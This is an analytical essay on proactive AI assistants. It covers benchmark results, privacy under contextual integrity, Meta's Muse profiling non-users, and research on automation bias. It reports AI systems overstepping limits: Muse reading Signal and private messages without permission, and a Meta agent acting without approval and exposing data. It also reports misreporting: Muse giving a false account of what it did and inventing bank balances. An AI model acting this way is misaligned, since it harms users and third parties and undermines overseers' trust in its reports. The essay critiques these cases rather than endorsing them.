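| Model | Stayed silent | Wrongly stayed silent | Too early | Did too much | Acceptable |
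|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30.1 | 7.4 | 10.5 | 7.0 | 72.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31.8 | 6.8 | 10.9 | 8.4 | 69.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 21.4 | 14.6 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.9 | 0.1 | 27.6 | 19.3 | 55.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.5 | 0.1 | 26.3 | 14.8 | 51.8 |

The two best models made no suggestion about 30% of the time, usually with good reason. They missed more needs than the other three but made suggestions too early about half as often. An evaluation that counted only missed needs would have ranked Gemini 3.8 Flash last of the five.

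Models could also improve their suggestions by looking up relevant stored information. When a response only alerted the person, annotators were more likely to accept it and less likely to find the help insufficient if the model had read such information first. An assistant may therefore have to read more of its user's data to make its interruptions more helpful.

Results could be worse in a real inbox. Every scenario in HALO contains a need, even if it is too early to mention it, whereas most emails require no action. When needs are rarer, a larger share of the same detector's suggestions are false alarms. But Pei and colleagues tested models rather than finished products, and the makers of Muse, dots and Duet can add filters that hold suggestions back. An AI model generated the scenarios, although human reviewers audited them, and a single annotator judged each response on behalf of a fictional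 person.

*When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) avoids the last of these problems. It uses unscripted group chats between people and the participants' own judgments of when an AI should have joined in. It accepts several good moments for the same contribution and treats lasting disagreement between participants as a real difference in preferences. That seems a better standard than a single correct moment. If a client asks to move Thursday's call, an alert at 9:10 is probably as good as one at 9:20, unless the user is in a meeting at one of those times.

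### What a long field trial should measure

The experiments make it plausible that a restrained assistant saves its users time, but none measured how much time an email and calendar assistant saves and wastes over months. A trial that did so should probably last at least six months, because use of both Copilot and Muse fell once the novelty wore off, and a five-day study therefore mostly captures first impressions.

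The comparison group should have a reactive assistant with the same AI model and the same access to their data. Otherwise the trial would have the same weakness as Chen and colleagues' experiment, and researchers would attribute the benefits of that access to proactive help.

Researchers could also have the software withhold a random tenth of its suggestions, then check whether users dealt with those matters anyway. This would give a direct estimate of *b*. With 100 users and 14 suggestions a day each, 60 working days would produce 84,000 suggestions, including 8,400 withheld ones, which should be enough to detect fairly small effects. The estimate would cover only ordinary matters, because withholding a warning that somebody was about to lose a benefit payment would be wrong.

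Withholding single suggestions can't measure annoyance that builds up over weeks. To measure that, the researchers should randomly give some people an assistant with a low threshold for making suggestions and others one with a high threshold. They should also let users adjust the frequency after a while, since the settings people choose once the novelty has worn off would be good evidence of how disruptive they find the interruptions.

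*Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) recommends recording the suggestions a system considered but withheld, and reporting how often it made no suggestion. Without such records, nobody can tell whether an assistant withheld suggestions or found none to make. Even these records would omit anything the system never considered, so someone would have to read a sample of the inboxes in full, with their owners' consent, to count what it missed.

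Researchers testing a proactive assistant should measure how long users take to get back to work after each alert, since reading the alert may account for only a small part of the time lost. They should also track missed deadlines and total time spent on email, including in the evenings. The results should cover everyone who received the assistant, including people who switched it off in the first week, because those users probably lost the most time and saved the least.

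## Whether an assistant can know enough without violating privacy

The HALO results suggest that an assistant may have to read more of its user's data to make better suggestions. Much of that data comes from other people, who were writing to the user, not to Meta or OpenAI. Whether the assistant violates their privacy depends on how a violation is defined. Defining it as someone seeing a secret is too crude, because the user has usually connected the inbox on purpose.

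### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed a more useful definition of privacy, which she calls contextual integrity, in a 2004 article and her book *Privacy in Context* (2010). Under this definition, people keep their privacy when information flows according to the norms of the setting in which they shared it. For example, a doctor may share a patient's medical information with a specialist, but not with the patient's employer, even if the employer would find it useful.

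Nissenbaum describes any flow of information by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the terms of transmission, such as confidentiality. Changing just one of them can break a norm.

Suppose Dana emails a friend that she has kidney disease and has to eat less salt. Three weeks later the friend is organizing a dinner for six, and an assistant that has read the email helps choose the restaurant.

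| Parameter | Dana's email | Private suggestion to the friend | Invitation drafted for all the guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Dana | The assistant | The friend, using the assistant's draft |
| Recipient | The friend | The friend | Dana and four other guests |
| Subject | Dana | Dana | Dana |
| Type of information | Diagnosis and diet | Diet | Diagnosis and diet |
| Terms of transmission | In confidence | A reminder to someone who already knows | Dana hasn't agreed |

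Most people would probably welcome the private suggestion, since a thoughtful friend would have remembered the same thing. The invitation tells four people about an illness that Dana may have wanted to keep quiet, and a friend in a hurry might approve sending it. The assistant could also write "one guest needs low-salt food" on the booking form, which informs the restaurant without naming anyone. The assistant has the same information in each case, so limiting that information isn't the only way to protect Dana.

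The table leaves out the flow of Dana's email to the maker's computers, which had to happen before the assistant could suggest anything. Spam filters have read people's mail for decades, and hardly anyone thinks of this as sharing it with another person. But filtering spam doesn't require storing a note that Dana is ill, whereas an assistant could use that note when helping to plan the next dinner.

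Contextual integrity doesn't settle such cases by itself, because people haven't yet agreed on norms for assistants. Nissenbaum treats a departure from existing norms as a warning, then asks whether the new flow of information serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one. An assistant plausibly serves a friendship when it chooses a restaurant where Dana can eat, but not when it studies emails to find out when a friend is easiest to persuade.

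### Four separate problems

Privacy complaints about assistants often run together four things that need different remedies.

Collecting data is a problem when the assistant reads or stores more than it needs to help. It needed only one line of Dana's email to choose the restaurant, but it read all of it, which could have included details about her marriage.

An assistant can infer things that nobody has said. If Dana had never mentioned her illness, the assistant might have guessed it from two offers of a lift to the hospital and a cancelled holiday. Contextual integrity is a little awkward to apply here, since an inferred fact has no sender and nobody has broken a confidence. It still applies to the question of whether this type of information about Dana should reach this recipient. A wrong guess does a different harm, because Dana's friend may start treating her as ill when she isn't.

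The group invitation is an example of disclosure to the wrong person. A careless draft, a software fault or a shared link can cause this. Outsiders can also try to make an assistant hand over data by hiding instructions in an incoming message, and makers build defences against this.

Finally, the data may concern people who never agreed to its use. Dana didn't install the assistant, and she could reasonably object to a company's computers keeping notes on her health, even if the notes never leak.

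Solving one of these problems can make another worse. To recognize that the invitation is a mistake, the assistant has to know that the other guests haven't heard about Dana's illness, which requires keeping track of who has told what to whom.

### What Muse records

Muse is the best documented of the current products, partly because Meta lets users open the files that contain its notes and instructions. Time's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) analysed the instructions in October. Every hour, Muse updates pages about its user and about people mentioned in the chats, messages and emails it has read. The pages cover how the user met each person, what interests they share and what they have argued about, including "tensions and alliances" within a social group. Every night, it also analyses the day's conversations with its user.

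WIRED published a similar account the same month, using prompts that Karan Joshi, an AI safety researcher, had extracted from Muse. According to Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026), which summarizes WIRED's findings, Muse's page on each person has headings that include Facts, History, Open Threads and Strengthening. Muse may record that someone is moving house, that two people have made up after a quarrel, how close they are and what their relationship seems to need. Under "Strengthening", it suggests ways to improve the relationship, such as conversation starters. Muse also has pages for colleagues and for people the user only follows online. Joshi said "they're trying to know you like a friend", a remark also quoted in *Meta's Muse Is Spying on All Your Friends and Family* (Wilkins, 2026).

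A considerate assistant needs some of this information, such as a date to remember a birthday or a note about salt to choose a restaurant for Dana. An hourly record of what a friendship needs goes far beyond that, and it is hard to see how it would catch a forgotten invoice or missed deadline.

Meta also wants Muse to infer goals that users "have not said out loud" and to notice which prompts work on them. Meta's instructions include the example note "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM". The example shows what Meta wants Muse to look for, but it doesn't prove that Muse has written such a note about a real person or that such nudges change what people decide.

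To limit wrong guesses, Meta tells Muse to rely only on the evidence it has and to treat inventing a detail as worse than writing nothing. That seems sensible, but it doesn't address correct guesses. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, finds both wrong and correct guesses worrying, for different reasons.

The instructions also describe Muse agents teaching each other through "shared lessons", for example about when nudges are most persuasive. Muse is supposed to remove names and other identifying details first. Meta told Time that it uses these lessons to improve the product as a whole and doesn't pass them directly between users' virtual machines. It says users' data don't go to its advertising system or to other people's agents. If the identifying details are removed successfully, a lesson such as "people like dietary reminders before they book" doesn't harm Dana. But this is difficult,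 because a rare illness and a job title can identify somebody without a name.

Meta did not dispute Time's findings. It replied that Muse remembers what matters to its users, "including information about others that you choose to share". The user makes that choice, so Dana has no say in it. She can't see or correct her page, and she may not know it exists. Krištopaitytė (2026) writes in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* that "there's no way to opt out" for people in Dana's position. European data protection law requires the maker to justify such processing, but Dana would have to find out about it before she could challenge it.

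Scientific American's *Social Media Sites Can Profile Your Contacts* traces the complaint to 2011, when an advocacy group in Ireland made accusations against Facebook that drew attention to "shadow profiles" of people who had never joined. Those worries were largely about uploaded address books, but a Muse page can include details of a person's illness or quarrel as well as their phone number.

Time reported that Muse had four million users in early October. If each had pages on 50 people, there would be 200 million pages, and someone with ten friends on Muse would be the subject of ten of them. According to Meta, one user's agent cannot access another user's virtual machine. This protection matters because ten partial accounts of a person would reveal much more if somebody combined them.

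All this evidence concerns what Meta has told Muse to write. A sample of real pages, checked by the people they describe, would better show how much Muse records and how often it is wrong.

### Real messages and invented bank balances

In November, *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) described more than two dozen internal posts, which Paul reviewed for Reuters, in which Meta employees complained about Muse. Some of the complaints concern private data that Muse could read, and others concern data that it may have made up.

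The case of the employee whose phone reminded her to answer her sister's Signal message is realistic. Reuters worked with staff at Signal and at the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, to test whether Muse could read Signal messages when asked. On an Android phone, it took the text from notifications. On an Apple laptop, it combined the screenshot function with accessibility tools meant for people with disabilities. In both cases it bypassed the tool for choosing which apps to connect and relied on permissions users had granted during setup.

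iPhones blocked the same requests, as Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026) notes, and nothing in the tests suggests that Muse broke Signal's encryption. The testers had to ask for the messages, so their results confirm only that Muse could reach them. The evidence that it did so unasked comes from the employees.

Meta called the cases "isolated incidents". It told Ma that Mac users have to allow accessibility and screen recording, then confirm the choice on a settings screen, which was similar to its answer about Android phones. A person can do all that without realizing that it lets Muse read chats in an app they never connected.

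An employee who used Muse for fishing weather and tides received an unexpected update that listed his balances as $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He had never told Muse about a bank account and feared that the figures were somebody else's. Colleagues reported getting messages about a childcare request they hadn't made and products they hadn't ordered.

Meta said that many of these messages were hallucinations, made up by the model, and that it had already dealt with them. A member of its Superintelligence team blamed built-in prompts designed to engage users between sessions, and said the made-up messages tended to involve uncomfortable subjects such as money and security. Ma's article says the messages "were confirmed as hallucinations" but doesn't say who confirmed it, and Reuters could not establish whether the balances were real.

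Meta's explanation is plausible. A model told to start a conversation when it has nothing to report may well invent something, and it can invent a balance to the cent as easily as a round number. If so, the message was alarming but leaked nobody's finances. But the user couldn't tell whether the figures were invented or came from someone's account. Meta could probably settle the question by checking whether any connected accounts held those sums that day and letting an outsider verify the answer.

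Regulators may force companies to address this question. MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) reports that Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, is leading an investigation by several states into the profiles and the reported exposure of data such as bank balances. The investigation is not a finding that Meta did anything wrong.

The best-known complaint came from Jason Aten, a columnist at *Inc.* magazine. In TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*, Aten describes privately messaging a podcast co-host about the new iPhones. Moments later, Muse suggested he write a column about them and offered to do the research. It also pointed out a message from his editor about having a column ready for Monday. Aten says he never gave Muse permission to read his messages, remembers refusing, and got a false answer when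 he asked Muse what it had done.

Meta's account of its permissions conflicts with this. The Reuters tests suggest that both sides could be sincere, because someone who declined to connect the Messages app might still have allowed Muse to read the screen. It is only a guess that this happened on Aten's computer. According to Paul, Apple has since changed its operating system to give people more control over what agents can use.

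This was an excellent suggestion by the standards used to argue for proactive help, because it was timely and relevant and included a deadline. Aten objected to it because of how Muse had obtained the information.

*Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed* (Washenko, 2026) reports that researchers reached 6,800 Muse conversations that users had shared, including some with internal company documents. Each shared chat had a web address containing a descriptive title and a random identifier, both of which could show up in searchable internet records, according to TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026). The users had agreed to share, but presumably only with particular people. Meta suspended the feature.

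In the other incident, which Freedom of the Press Foundation recounts, a man asked Muse to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. He says it accepted a bad price and gave the buyer his home address. The buyer drove for half an hour and left with nothing, because Muse hadn't told the seller that anyone was coming. Sellers often give buyers an address, so the type of information and the recipient were both normal for a sale, but the seller hadn't agreed to this one.

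### Confidential material at work

Limiting Microsoft 365 Copilot to what an employee can already open may not protect privacy, because in many companies employees can open far more than anybody intended. Someone in the finance department may have saved a salary spreadsheet years ago in a folder open to all staff. Nobody was looking for it, so it went unnoticed, but software that searches every available file will find it easily. Microsoft now offers its customers tools for tracking down such "oversharing".

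A reactive assistant would bring up a salary spreadsheet if somebody asked about pay, but a proactive one might include it in a morning brief for someone who was only preparing for a meeting. Access rights record who can open a file, but not why, or whom its author expected to read it. In Nissenbaum's framework, they specify who receives information but not the conditions under which it should be shared.

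Companies can also label documents as confidential and set rules to keep Copilot from processing them, but these can fail too. In early 2026 Microsoft acknowledged a bug that had let Copilot's chat summarize emails in users' Sent and Drafts folders despite confidentiality labels. It said that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorized to see. The damage was probably small, since the emails belonged to the people using Copilot, but Copilot still processed emails that the companies had set rules to exclude.

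Recall, a Windows feature that Microsoft announced in May 2024, collects much more, taking frequent screenshots so that people can search for anything they have seen on their computer. Security researchers soon showed that the preview version kept the text from these screenshots in an unencrypted database. Microsoft postponed the release, encrypted the data and made Recall optional. Signal still blocks it by default on Windows 11, according to Whittaker. A lawyer who turned on Recall would also be deciding for clients that it could record any of their documents that appeared on the screen.

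Assistants that can act may bypass access rights. Mann reports in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* that an internal agent at Meta took a step without approval, exposing sensitive company and user data to employees not authorized to see them. Meta confirmed the incident and said that no user data were mishandled. The oversharing problem comes from following access rules that are too loose, so tidying up old folders would help with the salary spreadsheet but might not have prevented the Meta incident.

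### How often models disclose too much

Incidents like these can't show how common unsuitable disclosure is. Researchers have tried to measure it with invented people and tasks.

*PrivacyLens* (2024), by Yijia Shao and colleagues, tested models on tasks such as writing a message with access to private information. GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26% of cases and Llama-3-70B in about 39%, even when told to protect privacy. The models did better when asked whether a disclosure would be acceptable. Apparently they could often recognize the privacy norm but failed to apply it while doing another task. A test that only asks a model questions about privacy will therefore make it look safer than it is.

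Mireshghallah and colleagues tested how models use remembered personal information in *CIMemories* (2025). They gave models profiles of fictional users, each with more than 100 personal details, then set tasks for which some details were necessary and others inappropriate. For example, a kidney condition might belong in a message to a doctor but not in one to a landlord. The worst model revealed 69% of the details it should have withheld. Models that revealed less were often worse at the task.

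OpenAI's GPT-5 did far better at first, wrongly revealing only 0.1% of the details after one task. That rose to 9.6% after 40 tasks, and running the same prompts five times raised it to 25.1%, because the model leaked different details on different attempts. Telling models to be careful didn't solve the problem, as they tended to share everything or nothing.

The newest of these models is GPT-5, and today's assistants use later models with extra filters, so their leak rates may be much lower. But even a low rate adds up in products that people use every day, which should worry their makers. If an assistant sends ten messages a day and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of disclosing something it shouldn't, the chance of at least one such disclosure within 100 days is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

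These tests also depend on somebody's view of what is appropriate. If Dana has told everyone about her kidneys, the invitation would be harmless, and an assistant that refused to mention her diet would be a nuisance.

### What the technical protections leave unsolved

Makers and researchers have proposed several protections, and none of them covers all four problems.

| Protection | Where it helps | What it leaves unsolved |
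|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Collection; less material to infer from or disclose | Inference from permitted data, misuse of those data, people who never agreed |
| Deletion | Stored data and future use | Earlier disclosures, inferences that survive elsewhere, people who don't know about the record |
| Processing on the device | Collection by the maker | Collection on the device, inference, disclosure in outgoing messages, people who never agreed |
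| Encrypted cloud machines | Access by the maker's staff | Collection by the assistant, inference, disclosure in outgoing messages, people who never agreed |
| Classifiers | Disclosure, if they recognize it | Collection, inference, records about people who never agreed |

Axios reported at Muse's launch that users could limit its permissions to a single task, service, transaction or period of time. An assistant with few permissions could still do much of what supporters praise. It needs only billing emails to notice that the internet bill has gone up, an inbox to find the unsigned contract, and email and a calendar to spot the clash with the school concert. None of these requires reading private chats, as Aten's column idea did. An assistant can probably know enough to help with a user's own bills and deadlines without much intrusion.

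Permissions work less well for Dana because they sort data by app, not by how confidential it is. An assistant that can read her inbox can see her diagnosis as well as her internet bill. Access to notifications can also expose data from apps a user chose to exclude, as the Signal tests showed. Narrower permissions mean the assistant has to ask for approval more often, and Meta's executives acknowledged to Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving by reflex.

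Deletion, which only the user can request, comes too late to stop a disclosure, and users may misunderstand what it removes. When someone asks Muse to forget a fact, the message that contained it can remain in the chat, and Time found that Meta instructs Muse not to point this out. Dana's friend could believe her diagnosis was gone while it was still readable in the chat. A thorough deletion would also have to remove whatever Muse had concluded from the fact, and it is unclear how Meta could remove anything it had learned from the fact and already used to improve the product.

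Processing data on the user's device keeps it from the assistant's maker. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes a desktop assistant called Coco, whose "Observer Agent" can run entirely on a powerful personal computer. The agent looks at screenshots, writes short notes on what the user is doing and decides whether to offer help. It learns from which offers the user accepts. The raw screenshots never leave the computer.

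In a week-long study with ten people, Coco's F1 score for choosing the right moments to offer help rose from 0.199 to 0.515. Unwanted offers and missed chances to help both lower the score, and a perfect score is 1. The result is encouraging because it suggests that an assistant can adapt to its user without sending a recording of the screen to a company. However, the study was small and short, and 0.515 is still far from perfect.

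Coco also collects a great deal, because it watches the screen continuously and infers and stores general statements about its user. The inference that worries Véliz therefore takes place on the user's computer instead of in a data centre. When Coco decides to help, it passes the relevant context to a second agent, which can search the stored statements for more. If that agent runs on a company's servers, the statements it retrieves leave the device even though the screenshots don't. Coco can also read any message from Dana that is on the screen.

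Encrypted cloud machines are meant to provide similar protection without the expensive computer. Meta's policies forbid it to look inside a user's virtual machine, but according to SiliconANGLE, David Singleton, a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told WIRED that it technically could. Meta plans to offer a "Confidential VM" that would keep even the company out, and said in October that it would arrive later in the year.

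Encryption that prevented Meta from reading the files would be a real improvement over a promise not to look. But the machine would still store a page about Dana, and Muse could still mention her illness in an invitation. Meta would also have to explain what happens to the shared lessons. If Muse kept sending them, encrypting the files wouldn't protect the information Muse reported from them.

Classifiers, such as the one Anthropic uses to catch leaks in Claude Duet, check outgoing messages. A separate design prevents Duet from seeing passwords and sign-in tokens. Passwords are the easy case because an assistant rarely has a good reason to send one.

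Dana's diagnosis is much harder to classify. Mentioning it is fine in a reminder to her friend, wrong in a message to the other guests, and possibly fine in a message to her sister. A classifier that sees only the message can't distinguish these cases. It would also need a record of who has already heard about the illness, which would require something like Muse's pages on people and their relationships. A cautious alternative is to keep all health information out of messages to third parties unless the user adds it. This would sometimes make the assistant less helpful. For example, it might not tell the restaurant about the salt.

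So far, messaging apps offer the most direct protection for people who never agreed to share their messages with an assistant. Signal blocks screen capture by default, which protects Dana even if her friend has never opened the settings. But her friend can turn the block off, and Signal can't yet offer it on Macs. Whittaker has called for an opt-out for apps that would cover files and notifications as well as screens. Dana's message was an ordinary email, however, and her friend can give an assistant access to the whole inbox without asking her.

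## Whether people check what the assistant suggests

The other dinner guests learn of Dana's diagnosis only if her friend approves the invitation without noticing what it reveals. The makers of proactive assistants also rely on users to catch wrong dates, bad purchases and replies to the wrong person before approving a suggestion. This works only if people keep reading the suggestions after months of nearly all of them being right.

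Suppose an assistant makes 200 suggestions a month and 10 of them are wrong. In the first month the user reads each suggestion properly and catches 8 of the 10 mistakes. By the sixth month the user is skimming and catches only 3, so 7 mistakes take effect instead of 2, even though the assistant is just as accurate as before. The change would be hard to spot from outside, because if the user approves every correct suggestion, the approval rate rises only from 96% to 98.5%.

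A more accurate assistant doesn't necessarily solve this. If the maker halves the errors to 5 a month and the user still catches 30% of them, 3 or 4 get through, more than in the first month.

Skimming can still be sensible. If careful reading takes an extra half a minute per suggestion, it adds 100 minutes a month and catches 5 more errors, or one every 20 minutes. That is not worth the time if the typical error puts a receipt in the wrong folder, but it is well worth it if one of the five quotes a client the wrong price. Over-reliance means relying on an assistant more than its accuracy on the task warrants, so it would be unfair to call skimming the filing suggestions over-reliance.

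### Why people stop checking

Psychologists first measured automation bias in aviation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had 80 students fly a basic flight simulator. Half of them had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do. It was very reliable but not perfect, and the students could check it against their instruments. When the computer failed, the students who had it did far worse than those who had only the instruments, with a much lower response rate, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000).

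A related study, *Automation*, compared performance on the same events with and without an aid. It concluded that having the aid, rather than general carelessness, caused the omission errors people made when the aid failed. People with the aid did modestly better on all the other events, which were the majority.

People leave suggestions unchecked partly because checking takes effort and usually turns up nothing. Rejecting a suggestion also creates work, since the user still has to find another time or write another reply. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes people's preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of automation bias.

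People also check less when they are busy. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that complacency sets in when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. This is a problem for proactive assistants, which often interrupt people in the middle of something else. Anthropic says it built Claude Duet for people "with more on their plates than they can track", and such people are unlikely to have much attention left for checking.

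A run of correct answers builds trust, which can make the next wrong answer harder to spot. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people missed wrong answers more often with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Everyone saw the 10 correct suggestions first, so the experiment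 can't show how much those suggestions contributed to the drop.

Sharing a decision with a machine may also make people feel less responsible for it. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots in simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but those who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may also tend to feel accountable, which could explain this result. Pilots were also prone to remember confirming signals that had never appeared, so asking users whether they checked a suggestion isn't reliable.

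Even when an assistant asks for approval, its draft can easily go without a proper check. The user may assume that the maker's safety software has already ruled out anything serious, while the maker assumes that the user has read the draft.

Goddard and colleagues reviewed the medical research in 2012 and proposed a strict measure that counts only cases where a clinician first reached the right answer alone and then dropped it for the computer's wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) gives the rate in that review as 6% to 11% across various medical fields. It also cites a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from a computer raised the risk of a wrong clinical judgment by 26%. With that increase, clinicians who would get 20 cases in 100 wrong by themselves would get about 25 wrong when given wrong advice.

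### Recent experiments with AI advice

The largest recent experiment, which Bengio and colleagues cite, is reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). Its 2,784 participants, all online workers, were asked to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had in fact prepared the figures themselves and knew which were wrong. Each person saw ten tables. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those contained a wrong figure.

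People caught some kinds of error far more often than others. They rejected 82% of figures with a typing mistake and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong place in the table, but only 31% of figures that broke the reporting rules, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

The researchers also varied the conditions at random. When people had to type in the right figure after rejecting a wrong one, they rejected fewer wrong figures, which suggests that effort matters. They also rejected fewer correct figures by mistake, so overall accuracy didn't suffer. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% had no clear effect. It also made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. This is some evidence that early trust isn't important, though three tables may be too few to build trust.

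People who were sceptical about AI caught more errors than people who liked it. Fewer than half of the participants answered questions about their attitudes, and the researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so the result doesn't show that making people more suspicious would help. The experiment also had no group that worked without suggestions, and some people would presumably have misunderstood the reporting rules even without them.

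Rosbach and colleagues avoided that problem by having people do the task twice. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with advice from an AI. They generally did better with the advice, but when it was wrong, it also led them to abandon correct estimates, at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent. Overall, the experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own earlier one.

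*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using language models and evaluating their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

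Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed recommendations on three cases and sound ones on three others scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both had sound advice, the gap on the other three was about 28 points.

This trial had no comparison group without access to AI advice, so part of the gap could be help that the second group never received. Other research suggests that wrong advice also does harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong advice made them much less accurate than they were with no advice.

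Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries on a military task. All were of similar age and had some university education. Each person had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

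In the easier rounds with AI advice, members of the public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of trials and cadets in 3.9%, counting trials with right and wrong advice together. For trials with wrong advice alone, the predicted rates are 18.2% and 8.3%. The public had got only 52% of the practice rounds right, hardly better than chance, compared with 77% for the cadets. People who are guessing have a good reason to take advice, but the difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

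The experiment also measured algorithm aversion, the rejection of correct automated advice because it comes from a machine. Kahn and colleagues counted it in about 45% of trials in both groups, which would make it far more common than automation bias. That figure is probably too high. The cadets' total of 516 trials is almost exactly what 236 people would produce if every easier round with AI advice counted, including rounds in which the AI agreed with them. The advice was right in roughly half of the rounds, so a 45% rate would mean that the cadets rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations. Many of them had presumably already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

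It is also doubtful that people rejected advice because it came from an AI, since both groups changed their answers slightly more often after advice from the AI than after advice from the human analyst. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people who kept their answers may simply have been confident in them.

Algorithm aversion does exist. Beck and colleagues cite research by Dietvorst and others, who found that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it does better than humans overall. A user might react this way after an assistant's suggestion leads to one embarrassing email. If they then reject 20 of the month's 190 correct suggestions, and each would have saved five minutes, they lose 100 minutes.

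### Why the results differ

| People and task | Did they answer before seeing the advice? | Effect of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists rating mammograms | No | Correct ratings fell from about 80% to between 20% and 46%, depending on experience |
| Online workers checking figures | No | They missed 18% of typing mistakes and 69% of errors about the rules |
| Pathology experts estimating tumour cells | Yes, two weeks earlier | They abandoned correct estimates at a rate of about 7% |
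| Public identifying aircraft | Yes | They followed it in about 18% of trials |
| Cadets identifying aircraft | Yes | They followed it in about 8% of trials |

The lowest rates come from experiments in which people answered first. Someone who has already settled on an answer can compare the advice with it, and may not want to back down. But the experiments differ in many other ways, and answering first offers little protection to people who don't know the subject. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people without medical expertise to diagnose written cases, then played them a recommendation from an AI. People changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of the trials in which the AI contradicted them. The researchers didn't score diagnoses as right or wrong, so this figure measures the AI's influence, not how often it misled people.

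Proactive assistants nearly always give their answer first, often before the user knows there is a decision to make. In this respect, their users are more like the radiologists than the pathologists.

How hard the advice is to check also matters. The online workers could spot a typing mistake by comparing two numbers, but to catch an error about the rules they had to understand the rules. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research that found the same pattern in medicine, where people deferred to the software more as its advice became harder to check. A user can check a proposed time of Friday at ten by glancing at the calendar. To check that a new insurance policy is better value, they would have to read two policies, which is the work they wanted the assistant to do.

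People are more careful with their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. When experts did tasks that matched their real work, the evidence for automation bias was much weaker or absent.

A trial with real patients is also more reassuring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some patients used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The researchers could hardly tell the notes of doctors who had its help from those of doctors who didn't, so the doctors don't seem to have been copying it. This doesn't prove that they would have caught its mistakes.

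Medical experiments therefore apply only partly to everyday suggestions. Users know their own calendars well and have to live with the result, which should make them more careful than online workers. But they may spend only two seconds on a suggestion in a busy corridor, while Beck and colleagues' participants spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the later tables. Errors are also much rarer in ordinary use. Researchers made 30% of the later mammogram suggestions wrong and half of the recommendations in the flawed version of the ChatGPT trial, compared with 5% in the invented case. If people grow less watchful as an aid becomes more reliable, they may catch a smaller share of its errors in ordinary use than in experiments, though there will be fewer errors to catch.

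The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what users of Muse or dots will do. The effect of difficulty seems more likely to apply to them, so people will probably catch most mistakes about their own plans and miss many about prices, contracts and rules.

### Approval prompts

The best public figures on approval prompts come from programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. For a long time it asked by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and it described the problem as "approval fatigue". By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

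A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most commands are harmless. Even a perfect checker would approve 95% of the suggestions in the invented case. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which is better evidence of whether people check. A plan is easier to understand than a single command and affects more of the work. However, some of the rejected plans were probably safe but not what the user wanted.

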